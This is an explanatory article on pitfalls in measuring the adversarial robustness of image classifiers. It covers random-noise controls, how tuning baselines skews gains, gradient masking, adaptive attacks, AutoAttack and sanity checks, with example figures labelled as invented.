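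In a linear model, random noise does far less damage than an attack. With $n$ weights of size $m$, an attack shifts the output by $\varepsilon mn$. Random changes mostly cancel, so they typically shift it by about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the random shift is about 55 times smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues used random noise as a control when they trained networks on altered digits. Networks trained with two kinds of random noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples, about the same as the 89.4% for a network with no such training. Training on FGSM examples cut the error to 17.9%, so the direction of the changes mattered.

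HOG may be more sensitive to noise than this comparison suggests. In a flat patch of sky, noise creates the only edges, and normalising the patch gives those edges as much weight as real edges elsewhere. If random noise caused most of the drop, the experiment would have shown that HOG classifiers are sensitive to noise, not that adversarial examples transfer to them.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how separate robustness to noise is from robustness to attacks. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) distinguishes average accuracy over general distortions from accuracy under the worst small change tailored to a classifier. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) notes that one kind of robustness does not necessarily carry over to the other. But *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural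 Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) presents evidence that the two are closely related, including that adversarial training improves robustness to noise. Even if they are related, a separate noise score is needed to tell how much of an accuracy drop requires an attacker.

The invented figures below show how the two controls work together for one classifier.

| Images | Clean | Random noise | FGSM |
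|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 50% | 31% |
| Held out | 55% | 45% | 27% |

Accuracy falls by 43 points on training images and by 28 on held-out images. Of those 28 points, noise alone accounts for 10 and the attack's choice of direction for the other 18. The extra 15 points on training images come from memorised answers. The relative drop is 58% on training images and 51% on held-out images.

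Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes on each input to check whether the real attack has missed an easy adversarial example. Here a few random draws per image are enough, because the goal is to measure the average effect of noise.

Using noise of equal size also requires knowing how large the alterations were, and one published check is puzzling. Hsain and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.83 between original and altered images at a budget of 8/255, where a similarity of 1 means that the pixel values are in exactly the same proportions. For a mid-grey image, changes within that budget can't bring the similarity below about 0.998. To reach 0.83, the image would have to be almost black, with a typical pixel value of about 14 out of 255. Either the alterations were larger than stated or the similarity was calculated from something other than ordinary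 pixel values.

The third control is to repeat the experiment with different random seeds. Hsain and colleagues say they didn't do this, or report confidence intervals, because of limits on hardware and time. But their results contain an accidental repeat, because the first and eighth configurations have the same HOG settings and differ only in the attack's budget. That budget should not affect a model trained and scored on clean images, yet the small neural network's clean accuracy was 48.5% in the first configuration and 42.0% in the eighth. Using the lower figure for the first configuration would change the network's relative drop under FGSM from 42% to 33%.

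The surrogate's random seed should vary too. Training a nearest-neighbour classifier involves no randomness, but the altered images used to test it depend on the weights that one particular copy of VGG16 learned.

### Findings that are less exposed

FGSM lowered accuracy more than PGD in all 32 combinations of classical classifier and configuration. Both drops start from the same clean accuracy, so replacing it with training accuracy can't change which is larger.

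According to Carlini and colleagues, when a single-step attack beats an iterative one, the iterative attack often contains a mistake. They are referring to white-box attacks, and in that setting PGD worked well here, leaving VGG16 with about 1% accuracy, compared with 18% under FGSM. AlexNet showed the same reversal as the HOG classifiers, with 77% accuracy under FGSM and 83% under PGD. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* also lends some support to the suggestion that PGD overfits to the surrogate, because it gives a similar explanation for why white-box attacks in general do worse on other models.

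Still, 32 out of 32 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because seven of the eight configurations have the same budget and surrogate and so are mostly different measurements of the same attacks. Hsain and colleagues acknowledge that using one dataset and one surrogate limits how far the result generalises. Memorisation could also contribute to the result if PGD's images stay closer to their originals, since the models would then recall more of the labels.

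The claim that HOG offers no immunity is also fairly well supported at the larger budget. Under FGSM at 8/255, the four classical classifiers scored between 13% and 18%, well below their cross-validated accuracies of 23% to 41%. Training images should be easier to classify than new ones, so memorisation can't explain the low scores. Noise might explain them, especially if the alterations exceeded the stated budget.

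Using training accuracy as the baseline affects comparisons between models much more. Hsain and colleagues write that transferred attacks hurt HOG classifiers as much as they hurt AlexNet, or more, and give AlexNet's relative drop as 14.4%. Measured from its test accuracy, the drop would be 8.3%. They also write that doubling the budget does disproportionately more damage. By their own clean accuracy figures, the first 4/255 lowers the kernel SVM's accuracy by 43 points and the next 4/255 by only 18. Measured from cross-validated accuracy, the first drop is about 2 points, so the damage does accelerate. Whether it accelerates therefore depends on the clean accuracy, which nobody has measured properly.

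The same doubt applies to the one change that looked like a defence, normalising contrast over larger blocks. This raised accuracy under FGSM by 29 points for both the kernel SVM and the nearest-neighbour classifier and by 9 points for the linear SVM, but lowered it by about half a point for the decision tree. Larger blocks may smooth out the attack's pattern, as Hsain and colleagues suggest, but they also increase the number of features from 384 to 1,944, which could make individual training images easier to recognise even after an attack. The two classifiers that gained most were also those whose clean accuracy was furthest above their cross-validated accuracy, so a test on held-out images might show a much smaller benefit.

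## What happens when baselines are tuned on clean data before the attack?

If researchers choose a baseline's settings by clean accuracy alone, the baseline may be far less robust than it could be, because settings with nearly equal clean accuracy can differ widely under attack. If they then choose the new defence's settings by robust accuracy, part of the measured gain comes from the difference in tuning. They could have got that part without the defence, by tuning the baseline for robust accuracy too.

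### Equal clean accuracy, unequal robustness

Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, trained image classifiers without any defence and varied only ordinary training settings: the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero), momentum (how much of one update carries over into the next) and batch size (how many images each update uses).

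They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a budget of 8/255 in two ways. In the transfer attack, the attacker built altered images on ten surrogate networks. In the query attack, the attacker could query the target up to 500 times and see its confidence scores. Some targets were single networks and others were ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks. The table shows results for an ensemble of five networks, each trained on a separate part of the data.

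| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 89% | 48% | 37% |
| 0.08 | 89% | 48% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 14% | 45% |
| 0.4 | 90% | 6% | 44% |

Someone tuning on clean accuracy would choose a learning rate of 0.2 or 0.4 to gain one point of clean accuracy. With a learning rate of 0.08, the same ensemble would be 34 or 42 points more accurate under the transfer attack and slightly more accurate under the query attack. If a new defence raised accuracy under the transfer attack to 48%, it would look like a large improvement over the clean-tuned baseline, even though changing the baseline's learning rate does just as well.

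### What the published percentages mean

According to the paper's abstract, a lower learning rate improves robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, and a higher one improves robustness to query attacks by up to 28%. Both figures match percentage-point differences for an ensemble of three networks.

| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
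|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 75% | 62% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 83% | 66% | 32% |
| 0.1 (default) | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| 0.4 | 92% | 2% | 44% |

The 64-point difference is between learning rates of 0.4 and 0.001. The improvement over the default is 59 points, and it comes with a 9-point drop in clean accuracy, which is more than the "minimal impact" that Zimmer and Karame describe.

The 28-point gain is of limited use because it comes from changing the learning rate from 0.0001 back to the default. The same change raises clean accuracy by 17 points, so a researcher tuning on clean accuracy would have made it anyway. For the ensemble, tuning on clean accuracy worked reasonably well against the query attack but badly against the transfer attack.

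The paper's formula for robust accuracy is also a problem, because it counts an image as robust if the attack doesn't change the prediction, even if that prediction was wrong. At a learning rate of 0.001, 17% of the clean predictions were wrong, so ordinary robust accuracy could be as low as 49% instead of 66%. Even then, lowering the learning rate from 0.4 to 0.001 would improve robust accuracy by at least 47 points, which is too large a gain to be caused by the scoring.

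The effect was much smaller on ImageNet. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20%, but clean accuracy fell from 69% to 47%, a loss few people would accept for that gain.

The same experiments show how the choice of baseline changes the measured gain from a defence. Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of settings for ones that resist both attacks and compared the result with adversarial training. The figures below are for a single network.

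| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, default learning rate | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Undefended, settings chosen under attack | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Adversarially trained | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Under the transfer attack, adversarial training gains 69 points over the default network but only 18 over the tuned one. Tuning the baseline accounts for the other 51 points. Under the query attack, adversarial training gains 42 points over the default network and 38 over the tuned one, so the choice of baseline hardly matters there.

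### Why the learning rate has opposite effects on the two attacks

Zimmer and Karame attribute the pattern to smoothness. A model is smooth if its loss curves only gently as the pixels change. A high learning rate makes large updates, which tend to keep training out of narrow valleys in the loss. Training therefore usually ends in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. Earlier work links flatness in the weights to smoothness in the inputs. Zimmer and Karame checked the link on 100 images and found the loss curved more sharply in models trained with lower learning rates.

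A transfer attack works on the target only if the target's loss rises in roughly the same direction as the surrogate's. The median cosine similarity between the surrogate's and target's gradients was about 0.25 at high learning rates and approached 0 at low ones, where the gradients were almost perpendicular.

A query attacker works on the target itself and has no need for the two models to agree. What matters is how far an input must move before the model errs. Let $c$ be the rise in loss that causes an error, $g$ the gradient of the loss at the original input, and $\sigma$ the sharpest curvature there. The size of the smallest successful change, δ, then satisfies

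$$\|\delta\| \geq \frac{c}{\|g\|} - 2\sigma\frac{c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

With $c = 1$ and $\|g\| = 2$, the guaranteed distance is 0.5 if the loss doesn't curve and 0.25 if σ = 1. The attacker may need a change only half as large against the less smooth model.

The theory is weaker for transfer attacks. Zimmer and Karame derive an upper limit on how often attacks transfer and claim that this limit falls as the target becomes less smooth. But their formula subtracts the target's curvature in the denominator, so more curvature raises the limit if nothing else changes. Their argument therefore has to rest on the target's and surrogate's gradients pointing in different directions, which they measured against one surrogate trained at the default learning rate. All ten surrogates in the attack also used default settings. An attacker who guessed that the target was trained at a low learning rate could train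 surrogates the same way and might do considerably better.

### When the baseline is an older defence

Many papers compare a new defence with adversarial training, which has its own settings. Tuning some of these settings on clean data is worse than choosing them at random, because it leads to a weak baseline.

*Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues, 2019) varied two hyperparameters of adversarial training, the attack budget and the share of training images that the attack alters, on MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers). Clean accuracy tended to fall as either setting increased. Accuracy under PGD tended to rise until the training attack became too strong for the network to learn from, and then accuracy collapsed. Tuning these settings for clean accuracy would therefore lead to as little adversarial training as the search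 allowed.

Choosing by robust accuracy alone has its own cost, as the SVHN results show.

| Selection rule on SVHN | Share of images altered | Training budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | – | 0.4% | 99.3% |
| Highest robust accuracy | 48% | 0.049 | 40.0% | 70.9% |
| Highest robust accuracy with a clean loss of at most 14 points | 22% | 0.032 | 38.3% | 85.6% |

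Limiting clean loss lowers accuracy under attack by 1.7 points but raises accuracy on clean images by 14.7 points, which makes the model better for most purposes. If only one of two papers applies such a limit, their "adversarial training" models may be quite different.

The best settings also differed between the two datasets. Duesterwald and colleagues conclude that no single choice works everywhere, which is a good reason to distrust baselines with settings copied from a paper that used other data.

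Reusing settings from ordinary training can also do harm. In *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2023) studied whether models that train first on clean images and then on altered ones should use the same learning rate, momentum and batch size in both phases. They tested 19,208 configurations on three image datasets, using about 50,000 hours of GPU time.

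Mendes and colleagues found that using separate settings for the two phases cut error by up to 80% on clean images and 43% on attacked ones. These are relative reductions, so a drop in error from 50% to 40% counts as 20%. They include cases where the first phase had poor settings, which had to be reused in the second phase if settings were shared but could be changed if they were separate. When Mendes and colleagues compared the best shared settings with the best separate ones, the geometric mean reduction was 9% for clean error and 5% for adversarial error, with a maximum of about 30%.

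The smaller figures apply to a researcher who tunes properly. If a model misclassifies 60% of attacked images, cutting those errors by 5% improves accuracy by 3 percentage points. Some of that gain may be luck, since using separate settings expands the search from 320 combinations to 2,560. Still, many papers claim gains of about 3 points, and a baseline with carelessly reused settings could lose much more than that.

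Mendes and colleagues found that the configurations with the largest improvements used lower learning rates and smaller batches in the second phase. They suggest that a model which already classifies clean images well needs only small adjustments to resist attacks.

### When to stop training

The number of passes through the training data is also a setting, and researchers choose it when they pick which saved checkpoint to use. In ordinary training, extra passes usually do little harm. But in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed that during adversarial training, robust accuracy eventually starts to fall on the test images while it keeps rising on the training images. This is called robust overfitting.

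Clean accuracy can keep rising while robust accuracy falls. In an invented but typical case, a model has 82% clean and 50% robust accuracy halfway through training, and 85% clean and 44% robust accuracy at the end. A researcher who picks the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy will pick the last one and lose 6 points of robust accuracy. The undefended models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on Caltech256 showed a similar pattern.

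Rice and colleagues found that stopping plain adversarial training early matched the gains of almost all the more elaborate methods published by then. Those gains could arise because a method that only slows robust overfitting will beat a baseline that trains for too long, even if it adds nothing to a baseline that stops at the right time.

Adversarial training with single-step FGSM can fail more abruptly. Mendes and colleagues describe "catastrophic overfitting", in which robust accuracy collapses after some training iterations. The choice of checkpoint could therefore determine the result of a comparison with such a baseline.

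### Two models and two selection rules

Suppose a researcher trains a baseline and a defence, each with many settings. For each method, the researcher uses validation images to pick one model by clean accuracy and another by robust accuracy, then attacks all four models on the test images. The table gives invented robust accuracies for the four models.

| | Selected on clean data | Selected under attack |
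|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30% | 38% |
| Defence | 41% | 45% |

The defence gains 11 points if both models are selected on clean data (41 − 30) and 7 points if both are selected under attack (45 − 38). If the defence is selected under attack but the baseline is selected on clean data, the gain is 15 points (45 − 30), 8 of which come from selecting the baseline on clean data instead of under attack. If the defence is selected on clean data and the baseline under attack, the gain is only 3 points (41 − 38).

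The like-for-like gains differ because selection under attack adds 8 points to the baseline and 4 to the defence. We would expect this if the defence makes robustness less sensitive to the other settings, which may itself be useful to developers who can't do much tuning. Reporting all four numbers lets readers see this, and requires no additional training if the researcher has kept the candidate models.

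A mixed comparison isn't always biased towards the new method. *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (Raman, Maini and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of turning a pretrained language model into a text classifier. The usual method adds a new output layer and trains the whole model. The new method appends a phrase with a missing word, such as "This movie is ___", and trains the model to fill it in. The paper tests both on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, with an attack that replaces words with similar ones. Accuracy under attack was 28.2% for the usual method, 39.0% for the usual method with adversarial training, and 42.9% for the new method without adversarial training.

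Raman and colleagues selected most models by clean validation accuracy, but selected the adversarially trained baselines by accuracy under attack. Their method's 3.9-point lead over adversarial training therefore corresponds to the 3-point comparison in the invented example, and this difference in selection probably makes their method look slightly worse than it is.

This mismatch does not affect the new method's 14.7-point lead over the usual method, because both models were selected on clean data. However, the new method used a batch size of 8 and the usual one used 32. Batch size made a large difference to some of Zimmer and Karame's ensembles under transfer attack. It is unclear whether it matters for language models under word substitution, but running the usual method with a batch size of 8 would settle this.

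### Equal tuning budgets

Even with the same selection rule, a model that gets more tuning trials will tend to score higher. Suppose the defence has no effect, and the true robust accuracy of both models is normally distributed across settings, with a mean of 35% and a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of five random settings then averages 38.5%, and the best of 50 averages 41.7%. A researcher who tries 50 settings for the defence and five for the baseline will, on average, find a gain of about 3.3 points, or about 6.7 if the baseline gets a single arbitrary setting.

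Nested cross-validation doesn't remove this difference, because it corrects for scores that are too high by luck, and the setting found in 50 trials really is better than the one found in five. The researcher has measured a real difference between two models but attributed it to the wrong cause.

Additional tuning trials have diminishing returns. Duesterwald and colleagues compared three search methods for tuning two settings and found that all three were close to their best after about 50 trials. One sensible approach is to tune both models until neither improves much and plot the best robust accuracy found against the number of trials, so readers can see whether the defence is still ahead when both models have had the same number. A defence with more settings than the baseline has a larger space to search, so it may need more trials before its curve levels off.

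Equal tuning can also mean equal computing time. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained image networks, each adapted to six small datasets with two kinds of adversarial training. It gave each configuration 140 minutes of tuning, because the networks range from 5 million to 90 million parameters and an equal number of trials would have given the large ones far more computing time. The large networks did best even though they could complete fewer trials, so extra tuning can't explain their lead.

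One of the two kinds of adversarial training was TRADES, which has an additional setting, β, that controls how much weight it gives to robustness. The paper fixes β at 1 because the standard version has no equivalent setting to tune. TRADES still did better overall. Fixing β is a fair way to compare the two methods without giving either a tuning advantage, but a developer who plans to use TRADES would tune β and might see a bigger difference.

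Equal computing time can be unfair to a defence if the baseline is undefended. In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, adversarial training takes about ten times as long as ordinary training. If an ordinary run took 7 minutes, 140 minutes would allow 20 ordinary runs but only two adversarial ones. With those numbers of trials, a defence with no effect would appear to lose almost 4 points in the earlier example. Neither equal computing time nor an equal number of trials is right for every purpose, so a paper should report both figures for each model.

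### The case for tuning on clean data

A baseline tuned on clean data represents what many developers would build, because they never think about attacks. In the invented example, such a developer would gain 15 points by switching to the defence with its recommended settings. That gain combines the effects of a new method and a new way of choosing settings. The developer could get 8 of those points by keeping the old method and changing only the rule for choosing settings, though this might lower clean accuracy.

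Researchers who tune on clean data also don't use the test attack to choose settings, so they can't fit the model to that attack's weaknesses. Tuning under attack can favor settings that make the attack fail without making the model more robust, such as settings that spoil the gradients the attack uses.

Selecting settings under attack also takes more compute, because it means attacking every candidate. This can be a serious obstacle for a large network, though some of the compute is avoidable. Mendes and colleagues found that a model's quality after adversarial training with a faster method, such as FGSM, correlates well with its quality after training with the slower PGD. They used the faster runs to decide which settings to try in the slower ones, which made the search up to 2.1 times as fast.

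These are good reasons to report a clean-tuned baseline, and the comparison is fair if the defence is also tuned on clean data. But if the defence was selected under attack, these reasons don't justify comparing it only with a clean-tuned baseline.

### When the choice makes little difference

Tuning a baseline on clean data rather than attacked data makes little difference if the baseline fails under attack at every setting. Undefended networks usually fail this way under strong white-box attacks. *CÆNL* (Alqithami, 2026) studied active learning, in which the current model helps decide which images people label next. On 100 classes of ImageNet, a new training method raised clean accuracy by about 1.7 points, to 73.4%. In related experiments, accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 was close to zero. If every candidate setting of a baseline scores below 0.1% under attack, the choice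 among them changes the measured gain by less than 0.1 points.

This floor effect depends on the data and the attack, so it's worth checking for. Under PGD, Duesterwald and colleagues' undefended SVHN network had an accuracy of 0.4%, but their undefended MNIST network had an accuracy of 17.6%, so other settings could do better or worse there.

A single score of zero does not establish a floor either. Zimmer and Karame's single network scored 0% under the transfer attack with the default learning rate, but 48% with the lowest one. Attacking a few baseline candidates trained with very different settings is a check that takes little compute.

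The floor also disappears when the baseline is a defence, because the choice of settings or checkpoint can easily change its accuracy under attack by several points. Claims to improve on an older defence therefore need the most carefully tuned baselines, especially since the claimed gains tend to be small.

### Tuning to one attack

If researchers instead select settings under attack, the settings may suit that attack and fail against others. For the three-network ensemble, a researcher who selected the learning rate by accuracy under the query attack would choose 0.1 and report 48%, but the ensemble's accuracy under the transfer attack would be 7%. Selecting by accuracy under the transfer attack would give 0.001, with 66% under that attack but only 32% under the query attack.

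One remedy is to choose settings by their worst result across several attacks. Zimmer and Karame searched for settings with high clean accuracy and a high score under the more damaging of the two attacks. For the five-network ensemble, they found settings that scored 62% under the transfer attack and 44% under the query attack. The averages for this kind of ensemble across all the settings in their earlier experiments were 43% and 39%. But the final scores come from the same two attacks used in the search, so they don't show how the ensemble would do against a third.

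The final test should include an attack that played no part in choosing the settings, normally within the same threat model. A researcher might choose settings using a short PGD attack on validation images, then run a stronger and more varied set of attacks on the test images. If the defence leads under the short PGD attack but falls behind under the stronger set, its settings were probably fitted to the PGD attack.

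*A Guide to Robust Generalization* trains models against a single attack under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, then tests them with AutoAttack under the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ norms and on ordinary distortions such as blur and snow. The $\ell_\infty$ test checks whether the models resist other attacks under the norm used in training, and the remaining tests check whether their robustness extends to kinds of changes that were not in training.

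A new attack gives an independent check only once. If the defence does badly and the researcher adjusts it, the researcher has used that attack to select the defence, so the next version needs to be tested against another new attack.

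## How can a weak or faulty attack create a false gain?

A weak attack misses adversarial examples, and missing them can only make a model look more robust than it is. The attack creates a false gain when it misses more of them on the defended model than on the baseline. This happens easily because many defences also change how well an attack works.

### Why the error doesn't cancel

Attacks often reduce an undefended network's accuracy to zero. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, and attacked all 10,000 test images with 20 steps of PGD. The network classified none of them correctly. No stronger attack could lower that score, so when such a network is the baseline, any overstatement of the defended model's robust accuracy inflates the gain by the same amount.

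The table gives invented figures for three models under the same weak attack.

| Model | Accuracy under the weak attack | Accuracy under the worst permitted attack | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Adversarially trained | 50% | 46% | 4 points |
| New defence | 56% | 15% | 41 points |

The new defence appears to gain 56 points over the undefended model, but the true gain is 15. It also appears to beat adversarial training by 6 points, but it is 31 points worse. Checking that the attack defeats the undefended network would not reveal the problem, because that check rules out only the crudest bugs.

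A weak attack can also overestimate the robustness of one ordinary, adversarially trained model more than another's. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the first attack in AutoAttack, the standard collection used by the RobustBench leaderboard, and then with all four. Under the first attack alone, one model had an accuracy of 61.2% and another 59.7%. Under all four, they had 58.6% and 58.1%. The lead shrank from 1.5 points to 0.5, so two-thirds of it came from using the weaker test.

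### Gradient masking

PGD needs a gradient that shows which changes raise the loss. A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

A model can do this merely by being very confident. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where y is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the input is

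$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

When $p_y$ is close to 1, every coefficient is close to zero. If there are two classes and the correct one's logit is higher by 2, the wrong class has a probability of 12%. Multiplying both logits by 100 raises the difference to 200 and lowers the wrong class's probability to about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. But the model still gives every image the same label as before, so the same adversarial examples still fool it.

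Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The model's gradients were zero for almost every pixel, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the attack work much better.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studies defences whose design necessarily masks gradients. It describes three ways this happens and a countermeasure for each.

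**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step that can't be differentiated. For example, a filter might round every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. But the filtered image looks much like the original, so the attacker can use Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real filter when computing the model's output but treats the filter as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

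**Stochastic gradients** vary because the defence uses new random numbers each time it runs, for example to resize the image. A change that works for one random draw may fail for the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws at each step, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when the defence passes the input through a network many times, making the gradient extremely small or large. The attacker can sometimes avoid computing the gradient through all these passes by searching only among images the defence would leave unchanged.

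Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of these, and to 55% on handwritten digits for the seventh. For some of the six, the researchers first removed adversarial training that the original paper had combined with the defence.

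The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. It scored 47% in the re-evaluation, close to the 45.8% in its own paper. This suggests that the re-evaluation was a fair test and that its attacks did not simply defeat every defence.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adaptive attack takes account of how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues argue that running existing attacks with default settings isn't enough, because researchers developed and tuned them on earlier models. The evaluator should ask why a known attack might fail on this defence and change the attack accordingly.

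Researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the whole algorithm. A defence may keep some information secret, such as new random numbers generated for each input, if the secret is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the model. A fixed random vector added to every output doesn't qualify, because an attacker could work it out by comparing observed outputs with expected ones.

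By 2020 many papers included adaptive attacks on their own defences, but papers still reported false gains. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the papers proposing them had attempted adaptive evaluations. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

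We can't estimate from these thirteen cases what share of all defences would fail, because the paper set out to illustrate a diverse set of strategies. But they do show that reporting an adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness by itself. Researchers have usually spent months trying to make their defence work, and then have to try equally hard to break it. Robustness is also harder to establish than to refute, because the claim holds only if every possible attack fails.

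### What AutoAttack tests

Croce and Hein wanted a test that would not depend on the evaluator's skill or patience. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
- **Targeted APGD** aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn and uses a different loss.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that moves the image into each of nine wrong classes.
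- **Square Attack** changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses the model's output scores but no gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries.

The three gradient-based attacks take 100 steps per run. Once an attack succeeds on an image, later attacks skip it, so an image counts as correct in the final score only if all four attacks fail.

APGD starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. It checks its progress at set points, the first after 22% of the steps. It halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size.

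The alternative loss deals with the scaling problem described above. Its untargeted form is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5, so overconfidence no longer hides the gradient.

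When Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. The best fixed-step PGD attack with cross-entropy loss left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Adjusting the step size lowered this to 54.00%, changing to the DLR loss lowered it to 50.47%, and doing both lowered it to 48.53%.

Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers with AutoAttack and measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the difference was more than 10 percentage points. Many of the gains claimed in these papers may have been smaller than that, so readers could not have reliably ranked the defences from the published figures.

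The averages also show why it is risky to copy a baseline's score from a leaderboard. If a researcher tests a new defence only with ordinary PGD but takes the baseline's accuracy from AutoAttack, the new defence has an unfair advantage. In the comparison above, the weakest and strongest of the four tests differed by 6.3 points, enough to make an ineffective defence look publishable. The opposite mistake is to overstate the baseline by quoting an old defence's original score after someone has broken that defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend using the lowest accuracy measured under any valid attack.

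### Whether all four attacks are necessary

For most adversarially trained models, the first two attacks find almost all the adversarial examples that the full set finds. Melis and colleagues tested three such models and found that adding FAB and Square Attack barely changed the results, although it raised the number of queries per image from about 1,440 to 6,680 on one model. A query here is one forward pass, which computes the output, or one backward pass, which computes the gradient.

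The fourth model that Melis and colleagues tested relied on obfuscated gradients, and the results were very different.

| Attacks used | Accuracy of the model with obfuscated gradients |
|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 35.7% |
| Plus targeted APGD | 24.4% |
| Plus targeted FAB | 24.4% |
| Plus Square Attack | 13.5% |

Melis and colleagues conclude that the extra computation isn't justified for ordinary robust models. That is reasonable when testing many versions of a well-understood method, but nobody knows beforehand whether a new defence masks gradients. Leaving out Square Attack would have overstated this model's accuracy by 11 points.

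Croce and Hein call even the full AutoAttack a minimum test for new defences. This is compatible with the claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A low AutoAttack score is enough to reject a claim of high robustness, but a custom attack might still do better against a defence that scores well.

### Random and purifying defences

Randomised defences are especially hard to test with a fixed set of attacks. Gradient-based attacks have to average over many random draws, and Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that existing gradient-free attacks also did poorly on randomised models. Square Attack, which is gradient-free, might therefore be least reliable on some of the models whose gradients are also misleading.

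Diffusion purification combines several of these difficulties. A diffusion model is a network trained to produce images by removing noise in many small steps. The defence adds noise to an incoming image to mask the attacker's changes, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and passes the cleaned image to an ordinary classifier. The process is random, and calculating its gradient requires working back through many passes of a large network.

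Early tests of these purification defences reported promising robustness, but they used flawed gradients and often only one random purification of each image. According to *Auto-ART*, Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that this robustness collapses when the attacker computes the gradients correctly and samples the randomness properly. A separate re-evaluation, DiffHammer, reached the same conclusion across several purification methods. Defences that purify an image repeatedly and take a majority vote also failed.

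Suppose an altered image fools a randomized system on 30% of random draws. A test with one draw will count the image as correctly classified 70% of the time, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

Voting over 11 draws protects an image only while the attack fails on most draws, so a modest improvement in the attack can defeat it. If the attack has a 30% chance of fooling each draw, voting seems to solve the problem, because the majority would be wrong only about 8% of the time. But if correct gradients let the attacker raise that chance to 70%, the majority would be wrong about 92% of the time.

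RobustBench mostly avoids the problem by restricting which models it accepts. Randomised and purifying defences don't have that protection, so they need their own adaptive evaluations.

### Sanity tests

Several tests can reveal a faulty attack without requiring a better one, by making comparisons whose result should be known in advance. The table lists tests recommended by Athalye and colleagues and by Carlini and colleagues.

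| Check | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Compare many steps with one | Many steps do at least as much damage | The step size or code is wrong, or the search is stuck |
| Increase the perturbation budget | Accuracy never rises | The attack isn't using the extra freedom properly |
| Remove the limit on changes | Accuracy falls to zero | The attack is broken or has no useful gradient |
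| Compare white-box and black-box attacks | The white-box attack is stronger | The defence masks gradients |
| Try random changes | They find no examples that the main attack missed | The main attack can be improved |
| Double the number of steps | Accuracy barely changes | The attack stopped too early |
| Fix a defence's random numbers | The attack succeeds | Something other than randomness is blocking the attack |
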